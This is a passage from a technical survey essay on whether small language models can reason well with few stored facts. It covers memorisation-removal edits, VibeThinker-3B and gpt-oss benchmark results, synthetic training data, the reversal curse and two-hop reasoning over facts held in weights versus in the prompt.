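Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the curvature test without the K-FAC approximation. Doing so is feasible only for small networks. They trained an image classifier on photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorise. Keeping just the 45 highest-curvature directions in the first layer preserved nearly all of its accuracy on photographs, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30 percent. When they applied the same procedure to the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise images rose and fell together.

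The choice of data for measuring curvature also mattered. In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10 percent of the photographs wrong labels. When they measured curvature across the whole network on only the correctly labelled images, the top directions favoured the real task. When they included the mislabelled images, the separation disappeared. In a language model, the choice of sample text may likewise affect which abilities the edit spares. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern may change in larger models.

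They also trained small transformers to infer a hidden rule from examples in the context. When trained on too few rules, the models first learned to infer new ones, then got worse at it as they memorised the training set. Removing low-curvature directions from one MLP recovered about half of the lost ability. This somewhat supports Karpathy's view that memory gets in the way, but only in a toy problem where memorisation had clearly hurt performance.

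In language models, the evidence that verbatim recitation can be removed is stronger than the evidence that factual recall can. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), removing about 0.002 percent of a 1-billion-parameter model's parameters stopped it from reciting memorised sequences without harming its predictions on other text. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025), disabling the parts most active in recall lowered factual accuracy by 15 percent and reasoning by 2 percent. Disabling the reasoning parts lowered reasoning by 14 percent and recall by 3 percent. Random cuts of the same size lowered performance by about 2 percent. The effect was selective, but most of the recall survived.

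An exact replication of the Goodfire edit would be useful. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a community project to reproduce it on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, so far lists the original figures as expected results and reports none of its own.

### Fast answers and slow answers

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to separate knowledge from reasoning without changing the weights. They gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models from the Qwen, LLaMA, Gemma, Phi and GLM families. Each model answered in a fast mode, where it had to reply with a single letter, and a slow mode, where it reasoned at length first. They counted fast accuracy as knowledge and the difference between slow and fast accuracy as the contribution of reasoning.

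On MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, reasoning added an average of 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. It lowered scores slightly in history (−1.4) and political science (−3.0). Reasoning can correct a wrong first answer, but it can also replace a right one with a wrong one, which happened far more often in small models. LLaMA 1B abandoned 52.6 percent of its correct fast answers, compared with 7.2 percent for LLaMA 70B.

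Yang and colleagues also found that size helps knowledge more than reasoning. (They state the reverse in their conclusion, but their abstract and figures support this finding.) From LLaMA 8B to LLaMA 70B, fast accuracy rose by 46 points, while the gain from reasoning rose by only 1.2. The small rise is partly a ceiling effect, since a model that already gets 81 percent right has few errors left for reasoning to correct. A better comparison is the share of wrong answers that reasoning fixed, which was 40.0 percent for LLaMA 8B and 38.1 percent for LLaMA 70B. QwQ 32B, a model trained specifically to reason, fixed 54.6 percent, against 33.9 percent for the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. That fits Li's finding that developers can improve reasoning without adding parameters.

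The subtraction counts some reasoning as recall and some recall as reasoning. A single-letter answer to a mathematics question can involve calculation inside the network, so fast accuracy includes some reasoning. The slow mode also improves recall. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning first helped models answer simple factual questions that have no steps to work through, partly because writing down related facts made the right one easier to retrieve.

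### Where facts and reasoning sit

Yang and colleagues conclude that knowledge retrieval happens in a network's lower layers and reasoning in its higher ones. They compared each layer's internal activity in the two modes and found that the lower layers behaved alike and the higher layers diverged. This is weak evidence about where each process happens, because a model about to print one letter and a model about to write an essay would differ most near the output anyway. The researchers also didn't disable any layers to test their conclusion.

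Experiments that disabled parts of a model do not fit a split of recall and reasoning into lower and higher layers. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* places recall in 15 layers scattered from 3 to 25, and reasoning in layers 1, 2 and 18. The Goodfire edit damaged factual recall by changing only layers 23 to 25.

A model may store even a single fact in more than one place. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, asking about each in six formats, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question and a statement to verify. If the model used one stored copy, learning a fact in one format should make it available in every format the model could already handle, but this didn't happen in 47.9 percent of the cases they could test.

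They then searched finished models for small sets of components that mattered for one fact in one format. In a typical test, disabling such a set cut accuracy on its target by 29 to 89 percent, but lowered it by no more than 8 percent on the same fact in other formats or on other facts. When a model reasoned step by step, it could often recover the answer by drawing on the copies used for other formats. So a model that fails a closed-book quiz after an edit may still store the fact, and may recover it by reasoning.

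Locating facts is also error-prone. An influential 2022 method identified "knowledge neurons" by measuring how strongly each neuron influenced a correct answer. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), the method picked out mostly the same neurons across 20 prompts, whatever the fact. Switching off the top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 points on average. These neurons seem to route information and favour common function words, so they influence the answer without storing it.

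### Why removable does not mean unnecessary

Even if a better edit removed every specific fact and left reasoning untouched, it would not show that a model could learn to reason without facts. The remaining weights were shaped by training on text full of facts, and the model may have needed those facts to learn to reason even if it can reason without them afterward. Goedecke's worry that models learn general techniques from concrete cases is about training, so no edit to a finished model can settle it.

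Ordinary training does nothing to keep facts apart from skills, so finding them mixed together in OLMo-2 does not prove that they must be mixed. Some developers instead set weights aside during training so that they can later remove what particular sources taught the model.

Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, claim to have moved towards a pure "logic core" by making a half-billion-parameter Qwen model forget facts while training it to answer from supplied text. Its recall of the targeted facts fell from 100 percent to zero, and it still answered correctly when the text was in its context. But they targeted only 15 facts, all linking a city to its country. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the forgetting caused the changes in the model's mathematical reasoning.

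Removing facts from a trained model supports a plan to train a large model on everything and then cut the facts out, which is close to Karpathy's view that models must grow before they shrink. But the Goodfire edit does not make the model smaller, because the rebuilt matrices have the same dimensions as before. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether developers could train smaller models that specialise in reasoning.

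Models that never learned the facts provide more direct evidence. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained on text from which the cues that identify specific entities had been removed. These models were better than ordinary ones at answering factual questions from supplied passages, and they scored about as well on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. A model therefore seems able to read a passage and draw a simple inference from it without a memory for names. However, these tests are much easier than multi-step mathematics or science, and removing the names leaves a great deal of general knowledge in the training text. Small models trained on synthetic text are a harder test of how well a model can reason when it has learned few facts.

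## How well can a small model reason when it knows little?

A model with 3 billion parameters can now match models more than 200 times its size on contest mathematics. It does much worse on hard science questions, which depend more on knowledge. This is the best evidence so far that a small core could reason well. But every strong small reasoner to date has learned from ordinary web text, or from solutions written by larger models that learned from it.

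### How Weibo trained VibeThinker-3B

*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo released in June 2026. The team started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a coding model that Alibaba had pretrained, and did only post-training, the stages that follow pretraining.

The team first had stronger "teacher" models write several worked solutions to each of a large set of problems in mathematics, programming and science. They threw out solutions with wrong answers or code that failed, then trained the small model on the rest, along with ordinary chat and instructions. A further round of training used only hard problems. Each had a worked solution of at least 5,000 tokens, and the team's earlier model, VibeThinker-1.5B, had failed it in at least six of eight attempts.

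The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This requires an automatic check for success, which compared final answers in mathematics, ran the submitted code against tests in coding, and matched answers or multiple-choice options in science. A model learns little from problems it always or never solves, so Xu and colleagues gave the most weight to problems it solved about half the time. They then rewarded shorter solutions in mathematics. If two correct solutions were 2,000 and 4,000 tokens long, their rewards changed from 1 each to 1.2 and 0.8.

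Finally, the model trained on the best solutions from its versions at each stage, and on following detailed instructions. The recipe resembles the one Karpathy predicted for a cognitive core, a small model that learns from much better ones.

### How it compares with much larger models

The table gives scores in percent. AIME26 is the 2026 edition of an American high-school mathematics contest, and IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. LiveCodeBench and OJBench are programming tests, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

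| Model | Parameters | AIME26 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

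VibeThinker-3B matches the large models on AIME26 and is a few points behind them on IMO-AnswerBench and LiveCodeBench. On GPQA-Diamond, it trails them by 12 to 22 points.

Extra computation at answering time helps more on competition math than on science questions that depend on knowledge. Xu and colleagues had the model write 32 solutions to each problem, pick out five key claims in each, and check those claims itself. They then chose the answer whose solutions held up best. This corrected about half of the remaining errors on AIME26, raising the score to 97.1, and 18 percent of the errors on IMO-AnswerBench. On GPQA-Diamond it corrected only 9 percent, for a score of 72.9, probably because repeated attempts rarely supply a fact the model doesn't know.

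### The compression-coverage hypothesis

Xu and colleagues explain these results with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They suggest that reasoning on checkable problems consists mostly of a few reusable procedures, such as searching for a solution, keeping to constraints, noticing errors and combining steps. A small network can hold these procedures and apply them to any number of problems. Knowledge of the world can't be reduced to a few procedures, because each new fact or rare situation needs its own space in the network, as the counting argument for founding years implies.

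They conclude that small models can reason deeply, while large models remain the natural place to store broad knowledge. This is a more modest position than Karpathy's or Altman's because it keeps facts in a large model's weights instead of an outside store.

The hypothesis predicts that a small model will fall short on knowledge but keep up with larger models elsewhere. The GPQA-Diamond results fit this prediction, but the OJBench results do not. OJBench consists of competition programming problems whose answers a computer can check by running the code, the sort of task on which a small model should do well. Yet VibeThinker-3B trails GLM-5 by 16.4 points there, slightly more than the 15.8 points on GPQA-Diamond. Xu and colleagues write that the gap is more visible on the science questions than on "competition mathematics or executable coding", which holds for LiveCodeBench but hardly for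 OJBench. The hardest programming problems may require knowledge in the form of a large repertoire of algorithms, but if that explains the gap, "reasoning" covers only the problems whose methods fit in 3 billion parameters.

Size doesn't explain the GPQA-Diamond scores very well either. Qwen3.5-4B, with only a third more parameters than VibeThinker-3B, scores 76.2. SmolLM3, the same size as VibeThinker-3B, scores 41.7, and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3-Think scores 46.2. VibeThinker's shortfall is probably partly due to its being built from a model that Alibaba had specialised for code.

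Researchers also disagree about what GPQA-Diamond measures. Li used it as the example of an ability that improves at a fixed model size, unlike factual recall, while Xu and colleagues use it to measure knowledge. The questions evidently need both reasoning and knowledge, so a score of 70.2 doesn't show how much of the gap comes from missing facts and how much from weaker reasoning. Xu and colleagues report no closed-book quiz on plain facts, which would have tested the knowledge half of their hypothesis more directly.

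### What VibeThinker already knew

Alibaba pretrained the base of Sina's model on a large body of text and code, and the teachers' solutions then added many more examples of how to solve contest problems. The model probably learned a lot of number theory, geometry and standard algorithms from this training, so it is not a core "stripped from knowledge".

Another possible explanation of the same scores is that contest mathematics requires a lot of specific knowledge, but of a kind that takes relatively little space to store and that the training covered thoroughly. Lenat and Feigenbaum, who held that competence comes from knowledge of a particular field, would have expected a program full of contest techniques to do well at contests and struggle in organic chemistry. The scores fit this explanation about as well as they fit a general reasoning core. To distinguish between the two, someone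 could give VibeThinker-3B problems in an unfamiliar subject, with all the necessary facts and rules in the context, and see whether its skill carries over.

The comparison with larger models also needs some caution. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the developers reported their own scores but took the rivals' from release reports, leaderboards and official records, so the models were not all given the same test under the same conditions. The developers' report also lacks a full set of ablations, experiments that remove one stage at a time, so it is unclear how much each stage contributed to the gain.

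A common worry with scores like these is contamination, meaning that test problems have leaked into the training data. Xu and colleagues removed training examples that shared runs of words with the tests, though such a filter can miss reworded problems. More convincingly, they also tested the model on eight LeetCode programming contests from April 25 to May 31, 2026. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* reports that these contests took place after training had ended. VibeThinker-3B made four attempts at each of 32 problems, and 123 of the 128 programs passed on first submission, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2.

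This makes wholesale memorisation of the answers unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about how the models rank. GLM-5, which beats VibeThinker-3B on every test in the table above, passed only 98 of 128, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 111. Because this test puts a 3-billion-parameter model well ahead of both, it probably measures how closely a model's training matched short Python puzzles.

The model has a more practical limitation as a reasoning core. Raschka notes that, according to its documentation, the developers did not train it for tool calling. A core that cannot issue queries cannot look up what it doesn't know, and training it to do so might weaken some of its other skills.

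### Strong reasoning with poor recall in gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a more direct measurement of the split between reasoning and recall. It describes two mixture-of-experts models whose weights anyone can download. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion for each token, and the smaller has 20.9 billion and uses 3.6 billion.

On SimpleQA, without web access, the larger model answered 16.8 percent of the questions correctly and the smaller one 6.7 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model of undisclosed size, got 23.4 percent. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, the two open models scored 92.5 and 91.7 percent without tools. The larger model therefore answered two and a half times as many factual questions correctly, but scored less than one point higher in mathematics.

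The models have settings for how long they reason before answering, and comparing these settings makes the pattern clearer. The table shows scores without tools, in percent.

| Test | 120b, low effort | 20b, low effort | 120b, high effort | 20b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 53.0 | 40.4 | 57.6 | 42.5 |

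At low effort the smaller model is 13 points behind in mathematics, and at high effort it nearly catches up. OpenAI believes the models do well in mathematics because they can reason at great length, and the smaller one wrote more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem on average. On GPQA-Diamond the gap shrinks only from 10.3 to 8.6 points, and on HealthBench it grows from 12.6 to 15.1. More reasoning seems to make up for a smaller network when the answer can be worked out from the question, but to help much less when the answer depends on something the model never stored. Both models score close to the maximum on AIME, which exaggerates how much the gap closes, but HealthBench has no such ceiling and the smaller model barely improved there.

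The two models' sizes fit Li's finding that total parameters predict factual recall in mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters do. The larger model has 5.6 times as many total parameters but only 1.4 times as many active per token. The extra parameters seem to add knowledge but help little with contest mathematics.

OpenAI may not have set out to build a reasoning core. It trained both models on trillions of tokens of text "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge" and filtered out harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Even so, the smaller model is close to what Karpathy's moderate version calls for. It runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, and OpenAI taught it to search the web, partly to improve its factual accuracy.

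With tools, which can include a web browser and a Python interpreter, the smaller model's GPQA-Diamond score rose from 71.5 to 74.2 percent, still 5.9 points below the larger model's score without tools. The test's designers describe its questions as "google-proof", so a search engine was unlikely to help much.

### Training on text that other models wrote

VibeThinker and gpt-oss were both first trained on ordinary human text. Several groups have changed this early training data, mostly by having one model write or rewrite the text another learns from.

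Microsoft's Phi models, which began in 2023, were the early precedent. Their developers trained them heavily on clean, textbook-like material, much of it generated by larger models. A later model, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus, was also trained on worked solutions and with some reinforcement learning. According to a summary titled *Phi 4 reasoningTechnicalReport*, careful data selection and supervised training gave the model transferable reasoning skills, and a little reinforcement learning strengthened them. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, it scores 81.9 on GPQA-Diamond and 73.6 on AIME26, roughly the reverse of VibeThinker-3B's pattern.

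The word "synthetic" describes who or what wrote a text, not how many facts it contains. A synthetic chemistry textbook, for example, still contains facts about chemistry. To find out whether a model can learn to reason from fewer facts, a developer has to control the facts in the training text as well as its author.

The French company Pleias came closer. *SYNTH* (2025) describes a dataset generated from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles on topics that volunteers thought every encyclopedia should cover, plus some specialised additions in fields such as law and physics. Smaller fine-tuned models turned these into exercises, including arithmetic problems, editing tasks, creative writing and questions with up to ten sources attached, but Pleias left out code. The generating models were often given the answer but wrote out reasoning as if they had not been, so that the student model would always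 train on answers built step by step.

Pleias trained two models on fewer than 200 billion tokens of this material, a little over 1 percent of what Llama 3 used. The larger one, Baguettotron, has 321 million parameters. According to its *Baguettotron* page, it comes close to the 600-million-parameter Qwen model on a combination of MMLU, grade-school mathematics and questions that require retrieval. The smaller one, Monad, has 56 million parameters and still scores above chance on the same tests.

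Baguettotron is the nearest thing yet to Karpathy's idea of a model that knows a basic curriculum and nothing esoteric, and it shows that a model can learn fluent language and simple reasoning from a far narrower range of subjects than the web offers. But Pleias made memorising the articles in the curriculum one of the main training exercises, and the model had plenty of room to store them. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, its 321 million parameters could hold about 12,800 bits for each of the 50,000 articles, or about 640 facts at 20 bits each, if training were perfectly efficient. When Pleias switched off the model's reasoning before the answer, performance dropped on most tasks, especially recall of encyclopedic facts. Baguettotron's memory and reasoning are therefore hard to separate, even though Pleias controlled every document it read.

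Matteo Saponati of Tufa Labs set out to build a cognitive core. In *building a cognitive core 1*, Saponati (2026) pretrained 0.8-billion-parameter models on mathematical text. One model trained on the original text, and the others trained on versions that another model of the same size had rewritten. Some rewrites spelled out the thought process, some explained the material from first principles, and some only rephrased it to be easier to learn.

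All three kinds of rewriting helped. On two mathematics tests, worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy more for the models trained on rewritten text than for the original model. On grade-school problems, these models matched the original model's final accuracy after training on three to six times fewer tokens, and on a harder set they did so after about 2.5 times fewer. The original model got most of the newly solved problems wrong even when the format of its answer was ignored, so better formatting does not fully explain the gain.

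Saponati compared two sets of mathematical training text and reports no test of factual knowledge. His experiment shows that explicit steps make text more useful to a small model, but it could not have detected whether leaving facts out makes any difference. He also leaves open how much of the benefit came from the rewriting model passing on what it had learned in its own pretraining, a concern for every project that uses synthetic text.

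Choosing existing data more carefully can also help a lot. *MobileLLM-R1* describes a 950-million-parameter model pretrained on 4.2 trillion tokens, about 12 percent of what Qwen3 used. It scored 15.5 on AIME, far below VibeThinker-3B but well above the 0.6 scored by a somewhat larger, fully open OLMo-2 model. In *Falcon-H1-Tiny*, the Abu Dhabi institute TII claims that a 600-million-parameter model outperformed larger ones after pretraining directly on long reasoning traces. *Front-Loading Reasoning*, from Nvidia, reports that models that saw reasoning data during pretraining did better after reinforcement learning than they would have with post-training alone. If so, developers cannot get a strong core by post-training just any small pretrained model, and VibeThinker may owe some of its success to the code in its base model's pretraining data.

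### Learning to reason before learning language

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) want to go further and replace next-token prediction as the starting point. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they argue that predicting text ties reasoning to knowledge. Most text records the results of thinking but not the thinking itself. A model that reads "5 + 3 = 8" and "2 + 1 = 3" can lower its loss by learning that an equals sign follows the second number, without learning to add. The researchers would instead train a network from random weights to solve problems for a reward, and teach it language later.

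In a test meant to show the weakness of existing models, six of them tried to write very simple programs in two deliberately awkward programming languages, Befunge and BF, which has only eight single-character commands. The tasks included printing a two-letter word, sorting five items and computing Fibonacci numbers, all of which the models could do in Python. The prompt gave the full rules of the language and up to ten worked examples. Average accuracy was 12 percent in BF and 29 percent in Befunge. With ten examples, all six models printed words in Befunge at least 72 percent of the time, but the best score on the Fibonacci task was 2 percent and none solved the factorial task.

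OpenAI's o1, the one model in the group with extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, did far better than the rest in BF, which Han and colleagues take as support for their view. But it still sorted five items correctly only 1 percent of the time. All six models date from 2024, and much stronger reasoning models have come out since, so the scores are an outdated guide to what language models can do. The test also mixes two difficulties, understanding the algorithm and counting accurately. To print the letter K in BF, a program has to raise a memory cell to exactly 75, so a model that understands the algorithm can still fail by miscounting.

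Han and colleagues tested their alternative in the board game Go, on a 9×9 board. A program that learned purely from reward won every game against one that had only imitated top human players. Against programs that imitated first and then learned from reward, it won 66 percent of games, or 92 percent when training kept the rival closer to its imitation of humans. Han and colleagues expect both methods to end up equally good with unlimited training and no such restraint. Developers usually keep some restraint on a language model, because without it the model can drift into gibberish that earns a high reward.

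They also ran a small experiment on Qwen 1.5B, with multiple-choice questions about which vector is perpendicular to a given one:

| Training | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 88 | 89 |
| Reward only | 94 | 93 |
| Example answers, then reward | 100 | 80 |

Training Qwen 1.5B on bare answers made it memorise them and stop reasoning step by step, and later reinforcement learning did not reverse this. But the model had already gone through normal pretraining and scored 89 percent before the experiment, so this is a result about fine-tuning. VibeThinker-3B was trained on supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning, the order that did worst in this experiment, yet it became a strong reasoner. The difference may be that its examples included full working, which Han and colleagues think teaches a model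 much better than bare answers do.

A proposed system would pair a reasoning network with an external memory bank. The network would see only a small context at a time and learn through reward when to read from or write to the memory. The system's proponents acknowledge the objection that knowledge and reasoning may be inseparable. For example, someone completing a sentence about unbearably hot coffee will choose a porcelain cup over a metal one, but it is unclear whether they infer this or remember what people do.

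A bigger obstacle is that Han and colleagues have not trained any language model this way. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, a random network has about one chance in 10⁴⁶ of producing a particular ten-token answer, so it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. They propose training first on logic games that use only a handful of symbols, then keeping the network's middle layers and fitting new input and output layers for language. They cite the common practice of pretraining on code before natural language as a sign that such a transfer could work. They leave open which games to use and whether skill at them would carry over to language.

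## Do models reason better over facts in the prompt or facts in their weights?

When an answer depends on a handful of facts, models usually reason better with those facts in the prompt. They can reverse a supplied fact (inferring "B is A" from "A is B") or combine it with another, which often fails when the facts are only in the weights. Facts in the weights still have an advantage when a model has to work out which fact it needs, and perhaps when it has to search through a very large number of them.

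Two invented facts, "Orla Venn's mother is Tess Harrow" and "Tess Harrow was born in Castrel," are enough to answer a direct question (who is Orla's mother?), a reversed one (who is Tess's daughter?) and a two-hop question that needs both facts (where was Orla's mother born?). With both sentences in the prompt, a capable model can answer all three. It does much worse if it has to recall the facts from its weights after learning them in training.

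### Turning a fact around

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on new text. A model fine-tuned on the first sentence will learn that Orla's mother is Tess, but it often cannot name Tess's daughter. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse in a 2024 paper. A likely reason is that the sentence trains the model to produce "Tess" after "Orla Venn's mother is", but never to produce "Orla" after a mention of Tess.

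Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared giving a model the same facts in the prompt and through finetuning. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities. For one group, the 3,600 training examples always gave the name before the description, such as the title of a film the person had directed. For another group, separate examples used both orders. Each test question gave a description from the first group and four possible names.

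The fine-tuned model got almost none of these right, although guessing would have scored 25 percent. It always chose names from the second group, because it had learned to produce those names after a description. When the whole training set was in the prompt instead, the same model was almost perfect.

Lampinen and colleagues then tried short syllogisms built from nonsense words. In one training example, all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. After fine-tuning on 69 such examples, the model did better than chance, perhaps because word association is enough to solve some syllogisms. It did much better when given the examples in the prompt instead.

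Having the facts in the prompt was less of an advantage in a richer test. The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. The fine-tuned model could reverse some relations, probably because the surrounding facts helped. For example, a model that has read that eagles have wings can use that to infer that eagles are birds. The prompt helped very little on the hardest questions, which were about categories for which the articles gave only the parent category.

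Several results limit what a small reasoning core could gain. Long prompts interfered with the model's answers, so for the largest datasets the researchers gave it only an eighth of the documents. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made the model much worse at using facts about them from the prompt. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, putting the facts in the prompt worked less well than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Those prompts held whole datasets, far more text than the few passages a lookup returns, so the result doesn't show how well small models use retrieved text.

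Developers can also make stored facts more flexible. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions. They then fine-tuned on the original documents plus this new text. On the celebrity test, this worked as well as supplying the facts in the prompt, and on many of the other tests it worked better. In the Orla example, developers would also train the model on "Tess Harrow's daughter is Orla Venn." But someone has to decide during training which conclusions people will later need, whereas a model that reads the original sentence can draw the conclusion when a question calls for it.

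### Chaining two facts inside the network

The two-hop question about Orla's mother is hard for a different reason. Balesni and colleagues (2025) found that models taught two facts separately often fail to combine them unless they write out the intermediate step. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation. A transformer typically retrieves single facts in its early layers. Those layers can identify Orla's mother as Tess, but the model then needs Tess's birthplace, and the later layers never learned to look up a fact from a name that emerged partway through the network.

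*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that models of different sizes often know two facts but fail to combine them, and that this gap does not shrink as models grow.

To see whether training could fix it, Wang and colleagues invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on some of the two-hop conclusions that follow from 95 percent of the facts, about 7.2 for each of those facts, or roughly 270,000 in all. They then tested the model on two-hop questions it had not seen.

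After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training set almost perfectly but correctly answered at most 9.2 percent of new two-hop questions about the same facts. When training continued for about 50 times as long, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. This jump, long after a model has memorised its training data, is known as grokking. The jump came earlier when the training set included more conclusions per fact, and with 18 per fact the model reached 96.7 percent before it had finished memorising.

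The other 5 percent of the facts appeared in training only as single statements, and accuracy on two-hop questions that combined them was still zero after 2 million steps. If a model had learned about Orla and Tess only from the two sentences above, longer training would not have helped it say where Orla's mother was born.

Wang and colleagues traced the cause by altering the network's internal signals and seeing how its answers changed. After grokking, the lower layers identified the person in the middle, such as Tess, and the upper layers looked up the second fact about that person. This required a copy of the second fact in the upper layers, but training had created copies there only of facts that had served as the second step in some training example.

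A model therefore needs up to twice as much storage per fact to do flexible two-hop reasoning from its weights. A model that reads both sentences from its context doesn't need a second copy in its weights.

A network that uses the same weights in every layer might avoid the problem, because a fact learned once would be available at every depth. He and colleagues trained such a network on the same kind of data, and after about a million steps it learned to combine facts it had seen only separately. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 new facts. When the new fact came first in the chain, the model could often find the person in the middle and complete the answer, but when the new fact came second, it found the right person and then failed to complete the answer. In the running example, a model that has just learned where Tess was born could work out that Orla's mother is Tess but still not give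 the birthplace.

The failure went away only with another long period of training or many more examples using the new facts. That is a serious drawback for a system whose facts change often. He and his colleagues point out that ordinary transformers don't share weights between layers, so the results may not carry over to commercial models.

### A task that favoured the weights

The best evidence for keeping facts in the weights comes from the same 2024 work. Wang and colleagues also tested comparison, in which a model compares an attribute of two entities. Unlike in chaining, grokking extended to facts that had appeared only on their own in training. Neither fact in a comparison depends on the other, so the model can probably fetch both from the same layers.

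They then set a harder reasoning task with a large search space. Their small transformer, after long training on the facts, was almost always right. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two of the strongest models of the time, had to work from facts outside their weights and did badly with every prompting style tried, with or without retrieval.

The comparison was uneven, because the small transformer had trained at length on this one kind of problem and the two large models had not. But it points to a real advantage of storing facts in the weights. Training could prepare the small network for any question about its facts, whereas a model that first gets the facts in its prompt has to find and combine the useful ones while it answers.

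GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro also predate models trained to reason at length before answering. Such models can search step by step and write down what they find, so they would probably do better on this task, but how much better is unknown. The nearest newer evidence comes from a test of smaller searches, described below, in which GPT-5-mini scored about 90 out of 100 when it had to combine two to four facts from ten supplied documents. That is good evidence that the model can chain facts, but the test doesn't cover a search over thousands of them. Rerunning the 2024 task with current models would show how much better they do. An outside store might also narrow the search, since a database can sort and filter rows before the model sees them.

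### Why a retrieved fact is more flexible

Reversals and two-hop questions may be cases of a more general weakness. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model learns a fact in the form its training task rewards, and may be unable to use it for a different task. The title comes from experiments, begun in the 1920s, in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored its food and water. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right places, so they must have learned the locations before they had any use for them. The researchers argue that training rarely gives language models this ability.

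The researchers trained transformers from scratch on several tests of this idea. In the simplest, the model learned 4,096 codebooks, each a list pairing 40 input symbols with output symbols. Some training texts listed a codebook in full, and others used it to encode a message. For some codebooks, the researchers left certain pairs out of every encoding example but kept them in the lists. The trained model could recite the lists, so it had stored these pairs in its weights, and it could encode with them when the list was in its prompt. Without the list in its prompt, it almost always failed to encode with them.

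In the reversal test, the model saw 20,000 facts in the forward direction and the reversals of 19,800 of them. When tested on the remaining 200 reversals, it got almost none right.

Retrieval fixed both failures. Lampinen and colleagues gave another model the relevant training document, together with some irrelevant ones, during both training and testing, and it used the held-back codebook pairs and reversals very well. Irrelevant documents alone brought no substantial gain, and neither did larger training batches, so the benefit came from the content of the relevant document. The idealised search always included the right document, which a real search often won't.

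The models also had to learn how to use a retrieved document. In the successful reversal experiment, 12.5 percent of the training texts contained a fact and its reversal together. Without those texts, the model with retrieval scored only about 12 percent on the held-back reversals. It scored about 6 percent on the codebook test when it had no similar practice.

A developer who removes facts from a core's training text may also remove the sentences that draw conclusions from them. Those sentences teach the model to use what it reads, so it would be safer to keep passages that state a fact and then use it, even if the facts are invented.

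Retrieval helped less when a task needed many steps. In a maze test modelled on the rat experiments, agents learned to reach 15 of the 20 objects in each maze, then had to find the other five, which had never been goals. Retrieved records of earlier trips improved their success, but they still did much worse than on the familiar goals. Finding an object takes a long sequence of moves, and a record of a trip to somewhere else provides only part of the route.

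Models sometimes combine stored facts without help. Lampinen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on separate documents. One stated that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and another that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. The model could then answer in German when asked to respond as Latent's AI. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that loose associations between the words may be enough to produce this result, and note that success rates in such experiments are usually low.

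### Writing out the steps

A model can also turn a stored fact into a fact in context by writing it down. If asked where Orla's mother was born, a reasoning model can first write "Orla's mother is Tess Harrow" and then recall where Tess was born, so it doesn't have to find both facts in one pass through its layers. This gets around the two-hop problem as long as the model can recall each fact separately.

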